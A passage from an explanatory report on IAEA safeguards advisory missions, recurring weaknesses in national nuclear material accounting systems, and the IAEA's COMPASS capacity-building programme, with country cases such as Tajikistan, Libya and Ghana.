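The mission report can contain three kinds of finding. A recommendation is advice on an improvement and must be based on one of the main reference documents, such as the state's safeguards agreement or the IAEA's implementation guides. A suggestion is a less formal proposal and can draw on other IAEA documents or the reviewers' experience. A good practice is something the state does so well that others might copy it, and merely meeting its obligations doesn't qualify.

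Suppose the hypothetical hospital had sent an old radiotherapy machine abroad without telling the authority. The team might recommend that the state require the authority's approval for every export of nuclear material, because the safeguards agreement obliges the state to report exports. It might suggest that customs officers learn to recognise uranium shielding, because one reviewer's own country trains its officers to do so. It might record a good practice if the authority sent every holder a photograph of each item with last year's list, so that new staff could find the items.

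Even a recommendation is only advice, but it may rest on a document that binds the state. If it rests on the safeguards agreement, the state may already be breaching a legal duty, and it has to fix the problem even if it disagrees with the reviewers. If it rests on a guide, the state may have a better way to reach the same result. The authority should therefore ask at the exit meeting which document each recommendation is based on.

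### What the state decides

Missions normally cover only safeguards, including trade in nuclear material and equipment. The state can ask for a wider review that also covers other areas, such as nuclear security (protection against theft and sabotage). The IAEA notes that this may be more cost-effective for countries with very little nuclear material. Two officials there may be responsible for all these areas, and would prepare for one visit instead of two. A wider mission needs reviewers with other skills and leaves less time for the accounts, so a state with a research reactor and poor records would probably be better off with a mission limited to safeguards.

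The state also chooses, in agreement with the IAEA, which facilities and other locations the team will visit. Showing only its best-run site can help the authority get a good practice recognised, but it misses most of the mission's value. The national reactor usually has a trained accountant and regular IAEA inspections, whereas nobody may have checked a university store's records for years. If there is time for only two visits, the better choice is one site the authority trusts and one it worries about.

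The state can also influence who is on the team, because the IAEA agrees the final membership with it. A typical team includes the leader, the coordinator, a safeguards inspector and a legal expert. A team of four has no room for anyone else, and only the legal expert is likely to come from outside the IAEA. A small state that wants advice from people who run an accounting system with two staff should ask for a fifth reviewer from a country like its own.

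The IAEA offers missions free of charge, according to its leaflet on assistance to states, but the 2021 guidelines also allow the host to pay for all or part of a mission through a voluntary contribution. A poor country would choose the free mission. A richer one might pay to leave the IAEA's funds for others, and its finance ministry may be more likely to read advice it has paid for. Even a free mission takes a lot of staff time over the preceding year, and in a two-person office that time may cost more than the flights and hotels.

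### Why a mission is not an inspection

IAEA inspectors check a state's declarations under its safeguards agreement. An advisory team comes at the government's invitation to give advice, and it does not weigh drums or take samples to test the declared amounts. A favourable mission report therefore means that the reviewers thought the system could keep track of the material, but it is no evidence that all the material is where it should be.

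The two activities are not fully separate. The Department of Safeguards runs both, and its head clears the mission report before it goes to the state. The IAEA official responsible for the country may help follow up on the action plan. The 2005 edition also called for IAEA staff who dealt with the country to brief the reviewers beforehand on the country's weaknesses and failures, but the 2021 edition dropped that passage. The main separation is that the inspector on the team must not come from the section that inspects the host state.

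A state whose problems are already visible to the IAEA has little to lose by explaining them to a mission. A government might reasonably fear that admitting a weakness will bring more inspectors, and the IAEA acknowledges that the subjects discussed on a mission can affect how much verification a state receives. But late or inconsistent reports can already bring more inspections, and a mission mostly reveals the cause, such as a vacant post or an outdated law.

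The harder case is when reviewers find undeclared uranium. The guidelines contain no instructions for this. The state would normally have to declare the material no matter who found it, and would be in a better position if it did so before the next inspection.

### What confidentiality buys and what it costs

The IAEA initially gives the final report only to the authorities concerned, the people who contributed to it and the IAEA staff who need it. The host decides whether anyone else may see it.

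Confidentiality makes an honest self-assessment possible, because the state has to write down where its system falls short and few officials would do that for publication. Some details, such as how a storage site is guarded, should stay secret in any case.

The main drawback is that outsiders cannot tell whether missions work, because they can count the missions but cannot compare the findings with what the state did afterwards. Small countries also cannot learn how a neighbour solved a problem they share, except where the IAEA passes on a good practice in general terms.

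Keeping the report secret can also make it less useful inside the country. The Asia-Pacific Safeguards Network, a group of safeguards authorities, writes in *IAEA SSAC Advisory Service Missions (ISSAS)* that one purpose of the report is to give the state an "Agency-blessed reference as leverage towards national decision makers". For example, an authority that has asked for a third inspector for years can use the report to show that the IAEA agrees. This works only if the people who decide the budget see the report, so the authority should at least send them the recommendations and the action plan.

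Full publication adds pressure from parliament and the press and shows donors what they could fund. It could also embarrass the authority over faults it volunteered, which may make its next self-assessment more guarded. The guidelines allow a state to publish the recommendations and its replies while keeping the self-assessment and site details confidential. This would let outsiders check the follow-up without discouraging the authority from reporting faults.

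### How many missions there have been

Between 2004 and October 2021 the IAEA carried out 24 missions in 23 countries, fewer than two a year on average. More than 50 IAEA staff and outside experts, from 25 states, took part.

At least four missions have followed. Bangladesh hosted one in 2022, the first to use the self-assessment, according to Yamada's *Fulfilling safeguards obligations with IAEA assistance* (October 2022). The IAEA's 2024 report to its General Conference, the annual meeting of its member states, lists a mission to Ghana, and its 2025 report lists missions to Bolivia and Cameroon. In all four countries, the mission was the first step of COMPASS, the IAEA's multi-year assistance programme for national accounting systems. The programme's first regular cycle, which included these countries, is now complete, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on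 innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

These figures give a total of at least 28 missions by June 2025. Even if the four recent missions were all their hosts' first, the number of countries would be 27, about one for every seven states with a comprehensive safeguards agreement.

### Tajikistan

Tajikistan is one of the few hosts whose own officials have talked publicly about a mission. It joined the IAEA in November 2001 and then had to create a regulator for radiation safety. According to the National Academy of Sciences of Tajikistan, the government ordered an atomic energy agency to be set up within the Academy of Sciences in September 2002, and this later became the Nuclear and Radiation Safety Agency. The country's comprehensive safeguards agreement and additional protocol both took effect in 2004, so the new regulator had to learn the basic accounting duties and the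 protocol's wider reporting duties at the same time.

*Working together to meet safeguards obligations*, an IAEA article by Mutluer from December 2021, reports that the government asked for an advisory mission to help it meet those duties. The national agency's director, Ilhom Mirsaidzoda, said the mission had helped his staff understand the requirements better and see how to make verification simpler for both sides. He recommended a mission to other countries. The IAEA had also held a national training course in Dushanbe in June 2018 and trained Tajik officials to use its reporting software. Tajikistan has since run courses for its neighbours and told them about its experience of hosting the mission.

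The article gives neither the date of the mission nor any of its findings. It reports that the director was satisfied, but not what the reviewers criticised or whether the government acted on it. One likely subject of the review is the regulator's place in the Academy of Sciences. Reviewers must check that a safeguards authority is independent of the organisations it regulates, and an academy may have laboratories that hold nuclear material. They may have asked about this and received a good answer, but no public source shows whether they did.

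In 2014 the IAEA also reviewed Tajikistan's preparations for a radiation emergency, at the request of the same Tajik agency, and that report is now public. The country has evidently been willing to let outsiders read about its weaknesses in one field.

The agency later took on a wider role in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear safety and security. The IAEA has announced that the agency has also become an IAEA Collaborating Centre and will host regional training on nuclear security. This growth fits Mirsaidzoda's favourable account, but it does not prove that the mission helped, since an agency willing to invite reviewers may have been improving anyway.

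### How missions fail

Because the reports are confidential, evidence about failed missions is scarce and mostly indirect.

The most common danger is probably a self-assessment with too little detail, because the reviewers have little time to fill the gaps. The best evidence comes from a different IAEA service, which reviews the regulation of nuclear and radiation safety and also starts from a self-assessment. At a meeting in Uzbekistan to prepare for such a review, the IAEA expert Hilari Mansua told officials that the IAEA's support and recommendations would depend directly on the self-assessment report, according to gov.uz's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) in Radiation and Nuclear Safety*. If a safeguards authority writes only that it "maintains a register of all nuclear material", the team will spend its first day finding out what the register contains and may never get to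 ask who is missing from it.

A mission can also fail because a ministry does not attend. If nobody comes from customs or the health ministry, the team will hear only the safeguards authority's impression of how customs officers treat a container of uranium, or how the ministry approves the purchase of a radiotherapy machine. The team will also be making recommendations for people who had no part in the discussion and feel no duty to carry them out. The Uzbek meeting had representatives from the ministries of health and defence, the customs committee, the security service and the national nuclear energy agency, among others. A state with a single hospital would need far fewer people, but still someone from customs.

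The IAEA and the state agree on targets and due dates for the action plan. The IAEA's training section tracks progress and recommends a yearly review, but it cannot make a finance ministry fund the plan. Work such as hiring an inspector or rewriting a regulation may therefore stall once the mission ends. To reduce this risk, the state is asked to report budget commitments in its self-assessment beforehand. An authority with none to report should raise the matter with its finance ministry before the mission, while the visit has the government's attention.

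The next step can be slow. Bangladesh hosted its mission in 2022, and in mid-2024 the IAEA reported that it was still discussing implementation activities with the country. The delay may have been due to the COMPASS schedule, in which a new cycle began only in January 2024, rather than to reluctance in Bangladesh. Officials who took part in the 2022 review may have moved to other jobs before the help arrives.

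A follow-up mission would show whether the state had carried out the plan. The IAEA recommends a follow-up two to four years after the first mission, because a state needs about two years to make real progress and a follow-up loses much of its value after four. Follow-ups seem to be very rare. If the IAEA's count of 24 missions in 23 countries includes them, at most one country had received a second visit by 2021.

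## The weaknesses that keep recurring

Mission reports are confidential, but the IAEA also assesses every state's cooperation each year in its Safeguards Implementation Report to the Board of Governors. The Board normally releases only the opening statement and some background. In June 2026 the Australian Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna, asked the Board in *Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) to publish only those two parts of the latest report. Most of the figures on weak national systems are in a section on areas of difficulty, which stays restricted.

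The fullest public version of that section is in the IAEA's *Safeguards Implementation Report for 2019* (2020). The IAEA had marked the report "for official use only", but a law blog, Arms Control Law, published it, along with the *Safeguards Implementation Report for 2018* (2019). The figures below are for 2019 unless otherwise stated. One state can appear in several counts, so the counts can't be added up.

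### No one to write to, and no law to use

In a quarter of the states with a small quantities protocol, or about 23 of the 94 at the end of 2019, the IAEA had no contact person who responded on safeguards matters. Some of these states had no safeguards authority. Others may have had a vacant post or an official busy with other work. These cases look the same to the IAEA, because its letters go unanswered in each.

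The 2018 figures can't be compared directly with the 2019 figure, which covers only states with a small quantities protocol. In 2018 a quarter of all states (about 45) had no authority or no responsive contact, and in another quarter the authority did not respond satisfactorily to the IAEA's requests. The IAEA did not repeat the count of unsatisfactory replies in 2019. In both reports it described the improvement over recent years as "only modest".

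Weak laws were about as common. In roughly a quarter of states, national laws and regulations did not cover all safeguards matters. In the example of the hospital with the radiotherapy machine, the government may have a good radiation safety law that lets an official demand details of the cobalt source. But if no rule lets the official ask for the weight of the uranium around it, the hospital could legally ignore the question.

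Ten of the states with inadequate laws had at least one nuclear facility under safeguards. Inadequate laws matter more in these states, because a reactor operator has to supply regular reports and may have commercial reasons to resist a recount. Some authorities also lacked independence from the operators they regulated.

### Figures that nobody in the country can check

In 20 states with nuclear facilities, the national authority had only a limited ability to validate operators' data before forwarding it to the IAEA, so governments were in effect submitting figures they had done little to check.

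This weakness is easy to fix at a research reactor, where an official only has to count fuel elements, but at a fuel plant the authority needs someone trained in statistics who knows something about how the plant weighs its powder.

The IAEA also found signs of bias, poor measurement or poor accounting by operators at 21 material balance areas. Some balances showed more material unaccounted for than random error could explain, or gaps in the same direction year after year. In other comparisons, the operator's figures disagreed with the IAEA's measurements, or the sender's figures disagreed with the receiver's.

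A biased scale can make it look as if material is missing even when nobody is stealing. Suppose a fuel plant receives 100 tonnes of uranium a year, enriched to 4 per cent, and ships all of it as fuel, but its shipping scale reads half a per cent low. Each year the books record 99.5 tonnes shipped and 500 kg unaccounted for, exactly as they would if someone had stolen 500 kg. After four years the gap has grown to 2 tonnes, which contain 80 kg of uranium-235, slightly more than one significant quantity.

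This weakness occurs only in plants that handle loose powder, gas or liquid, so it is found in countries with a nuclear industry and has little to do with poverty. In 2018 the IAEA evaluated the material balances of 83 areas handling such material. If it evaluated a similar number in 2019, about a quarter had a problem that year, although operators' measurements generally met international standards.

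### Reports that come late or never

The best figures are on declarations under the additional protocol, which 131 states with comprehensive agreements had in force or were applying provisionally at the end of 2019. That year 23 states sent no declarations. Sixteen had never sent one, and the other seven had sent some in earlier years. All but two of the 23 had a small quantities protocol.

A further 18 states sent declarations significantly late. Five of these had a nuclear facility, and ten of the 18 had been late before. In every year from 2013 to 2019, more than 30 per cent of states with an additional protocol had some problem with their declarations.

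| States with an additional protocol | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent no declarations for the year | 24 | 24 | 23 |
| Had never sent a first declaration | 18 | 17 | 16 |
| Sent declarations significantly late | 20 | 22 | 18 |

Individual states made progress that the middle row doesn't show. Four states sent their first declarations in 2018 and four more in 2019, yet the backlog fell by only two. Other states must have joined it by missing the deadline for their first declarations. A support programme would therefore have to keep helping states as they join the backlog, or reach them before their first deadline.

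Accounting reports had the same problems on a smaller scale. For 2018, 14 states with the revised small quantities protocol owed the initial report on all their nuclear material. Twelve states owed a total of 36 annual stocktaking lists and balance reports, down from 46 owed by 14 states for 2017. About 40 per cent of the missing documents concerned locations outside facilities, such as hospitals and workshops.

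Reporting improved somewhat in 2019. The IAEA received four of the five initial reports due that year and two that were overdue from earlier years. Among states without a small quantities protocol, the number that failed to send all their accounting reports fell for the third year running.

### Visas, inspectors and closed rooms

Inspectors need the state's acceptance, a visa and equipment that has cleared customs. In 2019 about one state in five restricted or delayed the acceptance of inspectors, and around one in ten caused visa problems, the same proportions as in 2018. Customs problems affected 14 per cent of the IAEA's equipment shipments outside the European Union, compared with more than 10 per cent in 2018.

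The model agreement lets a state object to a particular inspector, so a single objection breaks no rule. But if a state accepts only three inspectors, a visit may be impossible because all three are elsewhere that week. The IAEA noted that such limits sometimes left it unable to respond when its inspection needs changed.

Three states kept inspectors out of certain areas inside declared facilities. Their authorities had told the IAEA that those areas held no nuclear material, and the IAEA wanted to go in to confirm it. This is the problem of completeness on the scale of a single building, because nobody can verify from the ledger that a room holds no nuclear material. By the end of the year, one case was resolved and the other two nearly were. Five more states failed to provide timely access, equipment or services for planned work. In 2018, some states had also refused to let inspectors take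 wipe samples.

Some of the friction may be personal. *IAEA Safeguards* (Rockwood, Mayhew and colleagues, 2019), a study funded by Sweden's nuclear regulator, recommends training inspectors in negotiation as well as helping states build capacity. This training might help inspectors deal with a difficult plant manager, but not with a government that has decided to refuse access to a room.

### What has changed since 2019

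Later public accounts describe the same problems but give no figures. The IAEA's report for 2023 still listed the performance of national authorities and their accounting systems among the difficulties, according to a summary by the Japan Atomic Energy Agency. In a 2025 progress brief on COMPASS, the IAEA wrote that many states had limited legal frameworks, too little technical expertise and too few resources, and that some authorities lacked the power or the tools to oversee their accounting systems. In June 2026 the Permanent Mission of Japan in Vienna, commenting on the report for 2025, listed "delay or omission of reporting" among the remaining problems.

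The legal side has improved a good deal. At the end of 2019, 32 states still had the original small quantities protocol and ten NPT parties had no comprehensive agreement in force. By June 2025 those numbers had fallen to 13 and three.

This progress also created new reporting duties. The number of states with the revised protocol rose from 62 to 86 over the same period, and each state that adopted it had to send an initial report that the old text had suspended. The number of missing initial reports could therefore have risen without any state doing worse than before. It might also have fallen, since the IAEA had just started helping 19 states with overdue initial reports or declarations.

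The IAEA assesses each national system with an internal questionnaire, which it modernised in the year to June 2025. If it published the totals without naming states, outsiders could see whether the 2019 figures still hold.

### Four reasons for the same silence

In its 2019 report, the IAEA attributed the failures mainly to missing accounting systems and to authorities without enough legal power, independence, money or technical skill. A state can also fail because nobody in government cares or because it has decided not to comply. The IAEA's lists of causes leave out both reasons, perhaps because the agency depends on states' cooperation and so prefers polite explanations.

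| Cause | How it usually shows | What would tell it apart |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of means | Late reports, errors, long gaps when one person is away | Reports improve once someone has time and training |
| Lack of authority | The official answers promptly but cannot get data from holders | The official has a file of unanswered requests |
| Lack of interest | Unratified agreements, stalled bills, posts vacant for years | Nobody objects to anything, and nothing moves when help arrives |
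| Refusal | A clear no to a particular inspector, room or type of sample | The same state is competent and punctual in other matters |

Each cause needs a different remedy. A training course does not help an official who already knows what to ask for but has no power to demand it. A new law does little in a country where nobody has time to apply it. A state that refuses access for political reasons may continue to do so even if it sends well-trained people to every course.

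The cause is often unclear from outside. A two-month wait for a visa may be a deliberate obstacle by the government, or the consulate may take that long for everyone. The IAEA can check by asking how long other visitors wait. Silence is harder to interpret because any of the four causes could produce it, and several of them are probably present among the 23 or so states without a responsive contact.

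The missing additional protocol declarations seem to result mostly from a lack of means or interest. Nearly all of the states concerned have very little nuclear material, and a state that wanted to hide something could attract much less attention by sending a short, false declaration than by sending none. This is an inference from the kind of states involved, and it does not rule out concealment by any one of them.

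### What officials from 17 states described

The best evidence on causes comes from officials. In 2022 and 2023 the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation and VERTIC, a British organisation that works on verification, interviewed representatives of 17 states. Each state had recently brought a safeguards agreement into force, taken a step towards an additional protocol, or amended or cancelled a small quantities protocol. The interviewees had worked on the decision personally, most often as regulators, but also as diplomats or ministry officials. The project team sorted their answers into five themes and discussed them with the states and outside experts at a workshop in Vienna, which led to 24 recommendations. Mayhew's *Understanding States' Experience in Safeguards* sets out the results.

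States often lacked means because they depended on one person. Sri Lanka had been drafting the legislation it needed for its additional protocol since before the Board approved the protocol in 2018. In 2019 the legal expert responsible resigned and emigrated. The government could not replace the expert, partly for lack of money and partly because of the pandemic, and any successor will need training in nuclear law. In Saint Lucia it was often difficult to get permission for staff to spend even a few days at a course in Vienna. Visa trouble also affects national officials as well as the IAEA. Officials from some countries must travel to another country to apply for a visa for the training, wait there, fly home and then set out again.

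Cameroon didn't amend its old small quantities protocol until 2019, 14 years after the Board had approved the revised text, because it lacked information. Its radiation authority dates from 2007, and the country already had an additional protocol in force when it learned how simple the amendment was. An outsider could easily have mistaken the delay for indifference. Officials in the study similarly said that a tiny office may leave letters unanswered only because it is overloaded. Many of them valued regular reminders.

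Some governments needed a reason to care about safeguards. Benin brought its safeguards agreement into force, set up a regulator and passed a nuclear law because it wanted radiotherapy for cancer patients. Most of the interviewed states cited access to nuclear technology as a reason for acting, and as many cited their commitment to non-proliferation. The first reason is more convincing, because few officials would tell an interviewer that their government was indifferent to nuclear weapons. The study recommends that anyone approaching a country with little or no nuclear material have a credible answer to the question "what's in it for us?"

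Guinea-Bissau solved a coordination problem by making an existing interministerial commission responsible for safeguards. The government had created the commission to carry out a UN Security Council resolution on keeping weapons of mass destruction from non-state groups. A country with few officials can expand an existing body's role much faster than it can build a new institution.

The study suggests that a poor country may do better to house its regulator in a relevant ministry, such as health or agriculture, until it has enough capacity, although the IAEA prefers an independent authority. If a health ministry runs the hospitals that hold the uranium, its regulator would have to give orders to colleagues. The study's advice still seems right for a country with one hospital and 105 kg of depleted uranium, because the risk of a cover-up is small and the risk of having no regulator is large.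 The advice would no longer be right if the country decided to build a reactor.

All 17 states in the sample had acted, so the study shows how governments overcome obstacles but provides little evidence about governments that never try. It also covers only legal steps. A state can amend its protocol through an exchange of letters and then fail to send a single report, and the interviewees said that help needs to continue after an agreement takes effect.

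### What the failures do to the IAEA's conclusions

The IAEA listed all these problems but stated that it had found no indication in 2019 that, in its judgement, raised a proliferation concern. Late paperwork is weak evidence of a secret weapons programme, and the amounts of material involved are mostly small. In 2018, 59 states, including Iran, had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an additional protocol but not the IAEA's broader conclusion. Together they held 0.6 per cent of all nuclear material under safeguards.

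But the strength of the finding depends on how likely the IAEA is to notice something wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that one state in a hundred of a certain type is diverting material. Where the accounts are good and inspectors test them, the IAEA might notice signs of a diversion nine times out of ten. If it then finds nothing, the probability of diversion drops from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 1,000. Where the state sends no reports, the IAEA might notice signs only two times in ten, and finding nothing lowers the probability to about 1 in 125. Both states would get the same sentence in the annual report, but for the second it would be much weaker evidence that no material was diverted.

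Even if a state reports nothing, the IAEA can learn something about it from other sources, including satellite images and other countries' export records. These sources are more useful for detecting a large new building than a few containers.

The IAEA has moved in the same direction. It still drew a safeguards conclusion for 2019 for countries with the original small quantities protocol, such as Saint Lucia, but has since stopped.

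Weak reporting also keeps states from the broader conclusion. To reach it, the IAEA has to evaluate a state's declarations under the additional protocol and resolve any inconsistencies, which it can't do for a state that has never sent a declaration. Those 16 states make up about a quarter of the 62 whose evaluations were still open for 2019. The number of states with the broader conclusion has risen from 69 since then, but the number still waiting has not fallen.

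The IAEA can reduce inspections only after it has drawn the broader conclusion, so a state with a reactor keeps getting the full number while it waits. A country whose only nuclear material is in one hospital gets few inspections anyway, so the prospect of fewer gives it little reason to hurry.

### Libya, where inspectors could not check declared material

Libya brought its additional protocol into force in 2006. The IAEA drew the broader conclusion for Libya in 2018 but withheld it for 2019. The IAEA was still unable to verify what had happened to nuclear material that Libya had declared at one location under the additional protocol. It wrote that this had "eroded" its ability to apply safeguards effectively to the material.

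The IAEA did not report any material missing or accuse Libya of hiding any, and it gave no reason for the lack of verification. Security is a likely explanation, because rival forces were fighting for control of the capital for much of 2019. If so, the case fits none of the four causes well. Libya had declared the material, and the IAEA was still working with it on a solution. But material accounting only works if someone from the state can get to the building, and better records or more training would not have made that possible.

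Libya lost the broader conclusion for the whole country because of one location. The IAEA still concluded that Libya's declared material remained in peaceful activities, even though it could not verify some of that material. This narrower conclusion requires only that the IAEA has found no indication of diversion, so it does not mean that inspectors checked every item that year.

The IAEA treated Ukraine differently in the same report. Inspectors could not make a planned visit to a research reactor in Sevastopol, Crimea, which also held declared material, yet the IAEA drew the broader conclusion for Ukraine for 2019. It did not explain why the two cases differed. The amounts, the type of material or the length of the gap may have played a part. The IAEA has not drawn the broader conclusion for Ukraine for any year since, and the European Union attributes the latest failure to draw it to conditions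 outside Ukraine's control. A government can therefore lose the conclusion even if it has a competent authority and is willing to cooperate.

For 2025 the IAEA drew no conclusion about material that Iran had previously declared at several facilities, and it treated its inability to verify the highly enriched uranium as a proliferation concern. The European Union blamed Iran's persistent lack of cooperation. All three countries had declared material that inspectors could not reach, but the IAEA's response was much harsher in Iran, where the material was close to weapons grade and the government was the obstacle.

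## What the COMPASS programme does and what it has changed

Most weak national systems have ordinary problems that outsiders can help with, such as a single overworked official or a law that overlooks uranium shielding. Libya, Crimea and Iran were different, because more training would not have got inspectors into the places they could not reach. The IAEA's most intensive form of help is COMPASS, which the Director General launched in September 2020. The IAEA works with a few countries at a time, spending two to three years with each on its laws, staff, software and procedures. Eleven countries have taken part so far.

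### Why courses and single missions fell short

Countries with poor accounts could already send officials to IAEA courses or invite an advisory mission, and they still can. In the year to June 2025 the IAEA trained more than 358 people from 147 states, an average of two or three per state. A trained official knows what an inventory change report should contain, but she may have no legal power to demand the figures from a hospital, and if she changes jobs her replacement has to start again.

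An advisory mission looks closely at one country, but it ends with a report and an action plan. The state then has to write the regulation or set up the database itself, often with the same small staff that had no time to do it before. The IAEA's *Guiding Countries in Strengthening their State Systems of Accounting for and Control*, an account of an event in September 2022, explains that a mission establishes what a state needs and agrees a plan, while COMPASS carries out particular activities. According to the IAEA's *Progress brief Year 1 of the 2024–2026 cycle*, many states needed help that was "more sustained" and tailored to them.

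### Nineteen states that had never reported

In 2019, the year before COMPASS began, the IAEA tried something similar with the states furthest behind. Nineteen had yet to send either the initial report on their nuclear material or their first declarations under the additional protocol. The IAEA worked out the main causes of the delay, drew up a plan to help each authority and followed its progress. Within the year one state sent its first declarations and another its initial report, according to the IAEA's safeguards report for 2019.

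Two out of 19 is a poor result, although the effort was less than a year old and some of the states may have needed a new law before they could report anything. It is also unclear whether the help produced the two documents, because a few countries seem to catch up every year anyway. Over the whole of 2019 the IAEA received four first declarations and two overdue initial reports, so most of these came from states outside the group or arrived before the effort began.

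For 2020 the IAEA planned a broader initiative, which became COMPASS, for a different group: states that had at least one nuclear facility and expressed an interest in taking part. Putting facilities first makes sense, because a reactor holds far more sensitive material than a hospital. The condition about interest matters more for judging the results. The IAEA had chosen the 19 states because they had sent nothing, whereas COMPASS countries want the help, so success with them wouldn't show that the same method works in a country that leaves letters unanswered.

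### Who gets in

The pilot phase ran from September 2020 to March 2023 in Guatemala, Jordan, Malaysia, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye and Uzbekistan. The IAEA then opened COMPASS to applications from all states and selected Bangladesh, Bolivia, Cameroon and Ghana for the first regular cycle, which began in January 2024. Any state with a safeguards agreement can apply, according to the IAEA's *COMPASS* web page.

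The IAEA gave no reasons for its selection when it announced the four countries. It said the need for a robust accounting system is most obvious when a state plans a new nuclear facility, accepts the revised small quantities protocol or brings an additional protocol into force, because each step adds reporting duties. Bangladesh and Cameroon both fit this description, since Bangladesh was building a power plant and Cameroon had moved to the revised protocol in 2019. That protocol is open only to states without a nuclear facility, so by 2024 the programme had spread beyond the reactor states that the IAEA had in mind in 2020.

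COMPASS may still not reach the smallest and weakest offices. Somebody in the government has to know that the programme exists, write the application and get a minister to back it. About 23 states with small quantities protocols had no responsive contact person in 2019, and a state in that position is unlikely to manage any of this. The IAEA could make the first approach itself, as it did with the 19 states, but states that don't apply would probably take more effort for the same result than those that do.

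### The first year of the regular cycle

| Step | When | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Needs assessment | January to July 2024 | Advisory missions went to Ghana and Cameroon. Bangladesh had already hosted one in 2022 |
| Workplan | July to August 2024 | The IAEA and each state agreed on activities, dates and performance indicators |
| Matching | From August 2024 | The IAEA looked for up to three partner states for each country |
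| Delivery | From August 2024 | Workshops, training and legal reviews began |

Bolivia's mission took place later than planned, in March 2025, more than a year into a three-year cycle, so Bolivia had much less time than the other states to act on the findings.

According to *The IAEA Comprehensive Capacity-building Initiative For SSACs And SRAs (COMPASS)* (Aparo, Derrough and colleagues, 2021), the IAEA and the national authority assessed needs together in the pilot, which did not require an advisory mission. (Massimo Aparo heads the IAEA's Department of Safeguards.) The IAEA made the mission a standard first step in the regular cycle. This adds several months, but it gives the country a self-assessment and an outside opinion, and the IAEA and the state then choose their priorities under the mission's six review areas.

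The workplan turns the mission's recommendations into a schedule, which senior officials in the country must approve. Its value depends on the indicators, which the IAEA does not publish. For the imaginary country with one hospital and one university, a good indicator might be that by June every licence for a radiotherapy machine states the weight of the uranium in it. The country could more easily meet an indicator such as "two officials have attended a course", but it might still not know how much uranium it has.

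Each country has a COMPASS officer in Vienna, who can call on the IAEA's lawyers, its data specialists and the divisions that carry out inspections. Every three months the COMPASS team compares progress with the workplan and sends a summary to the director responsible. The IAEA should therefore notice within three months if a regulation is late, although the officer cannot make a parliament vote on a bill. After a stand-alone mission, the guidelines only recommend a yearly review.

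### What partner countries contribute

*The IAEA Comprehensive Capacity-Building Initiative for SSACs and SRAs (COMPASS)* (Aparo, Derrough and colleagues, 2022) describes how the IAEA assesses what a country needs and matches this with what partner states have offered. For example, an expert who has written accounting procedures at home might help a foreign regulator write its own.

During the pilot, the Czech Republic gave four webinars on national accounting systems, hosted three technical visits and sent an expert to one of the pilot countries. In November 2022, the IAEA took officials from the participating states to Austria's Zwentendorf nuclear power plant, which was built but never operated and is now used for training. Participants in the regular cycle have trained at a Czech nuclear research centre in Řež. A small country cannot easily arrange such training itself, and a new inspector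 there may never have been inside a reactor building before she has to inspect one.

COMPASS can also supply safeguards equipment, computer hardware and software, and the IAEA helps organise meetings between the safeguards authority and other parts of the government. These meetings may be the most useful part for an authority that has staff and software but cannot get customs officers to respond. Ministers may also pay more attention to a visiting IAEA delegation than to their own regulator.

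### The seven pilot countries

The IAEA's *COMPASS* summary in its annual report for 2023 reports 96 activities during the pilot, an average of nearly 14 per country. The pilot was meant to last two years and end in late 2022, but it ran until March 2023.

The IAEA reports that the seven states adopted new laws, regulations "and/or" procedures as a result. A law can give an official the right to enter a workshop and let a court fine the owner for refusing, whereas a procedure may be a two-page instruction to the regulator's own staff on how to fill in a form, which the regulator can adopt in an afternoon. The claim would be true even if one country had passed a law and the other six had only written instructions. No public list shows which country did what. The IAEA did say in 2022 that six of the seven had received training on the legal basis of safeguards and help with reviewing their laws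 and regulations, so most at least had their rules examined.

Malaysia gave the most specific account. Nurul Hafiza binti Mohamed Aliasrudin, an assistant director at its Department of Atomic Energy, called COMPASS a "game changer". She said that in two years it had helped her department find the gaps in its safeguards work, review the regulations, develop technical guidelines and licence conditions, and improve staff training. The licence conditions are the most concrete of these changes, because a condition binds the uranium holder as soon as it is added to the licence. When Malaysia later introduced export controls on AI chips, it already had officials who knew how to run a licensing system.

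Türkiye needed help because of its first nuclear power plant. Hatem Karakurt of the Turkish regulator said that the plant's staff had to learn nuclear material accounting while the regulator's staff learned to control the material. He praised the flexibility of the IAEA's experts. Türkiye also hosted an advisory mission between July 2023 and June 2024, after the pilot ended. This was the closest thing to an independent review of a country that had been through COMPASS, but its report is confidential, like the others.

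Both officials spoke at the IAEA's invitation or in its publications, and their departments had received the help. Their statements are good evidence of what was done but not of how well it worked.

### Ghana's nuclear law

Ghana gave up its small quantities protocol in 2012, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor, so it must send the IAEA the full set of accounting reports. Its mission took place in June 2024. That year the IAEA also held two-part online consultations to help Ghana write its procedures, and IAEA lawyers gave a briefing to prepare for a review of Ghana's nuclear law and safeguards regulations.

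The review ran from 11 to 14 February 2025 at the IAEA's headquarters in Vienna. According to the Ghana Embassy, the participants were Ghana's Nuclear Regulatory Authority, the Attorney General's Department, Ghana's mission to the international organisations in Vienna, and two IAEA sections, one for training and one for non-proliferation policy.

The government's lawyers were probably the most important guests. A regulator knows what the IAEA wants reported but usually cannot draft a bill alone, and a bill that reaches the justice ministry without warning may wait there for years. Ghana also avoided Sri Lanka's dependence on a single legal expert, because people from two institutions had read the text together.

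It also makes sense to review the law and the regulations together. The law normally settles who has which powers, and the regulations fill in the deadlines, forms and measurements, but they cannot give an inspector a right of entry that the law withholds. For a country like Ghana, a reviewer would want to know whether the legal definition of nuclear material covers uranium used as shielding, whether the regulator can demand data from someone who has no licence, and whether IAEA inspectors can get the short-notice access that an additional protocol requires. If any answer is no, training the regulator's staff won't help until the law or regulations change.

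Ghana's ambassador, Matilda Aku Alomatu Osei-Agyeman, called the workshop a significant milestone. The decisive step for Ghana's accounts is for parliament or the government to adopt the revised rules. Neither the embassy nor the IAEA has reported that this has happened, so the public evidence so far shows only a completed review. Laws take time, and the lack of news after less than two years is not a sign of failure.

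### Bangladesh rehearses an inspection

According to IAEA records, Bangladesh has had a safeguards agreement in force since 1982. It also has an additional protocol. For decades its main nuclear facility was a small research reactor. Two power reactors at Rooppur, about 160 kilometres north-west of Dhaka, make accounting for nuclear material a much larger job. According to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, they have a combined capacity of 2,400 megawatts and are expected to enter commercial operation in 2026 and 2027.

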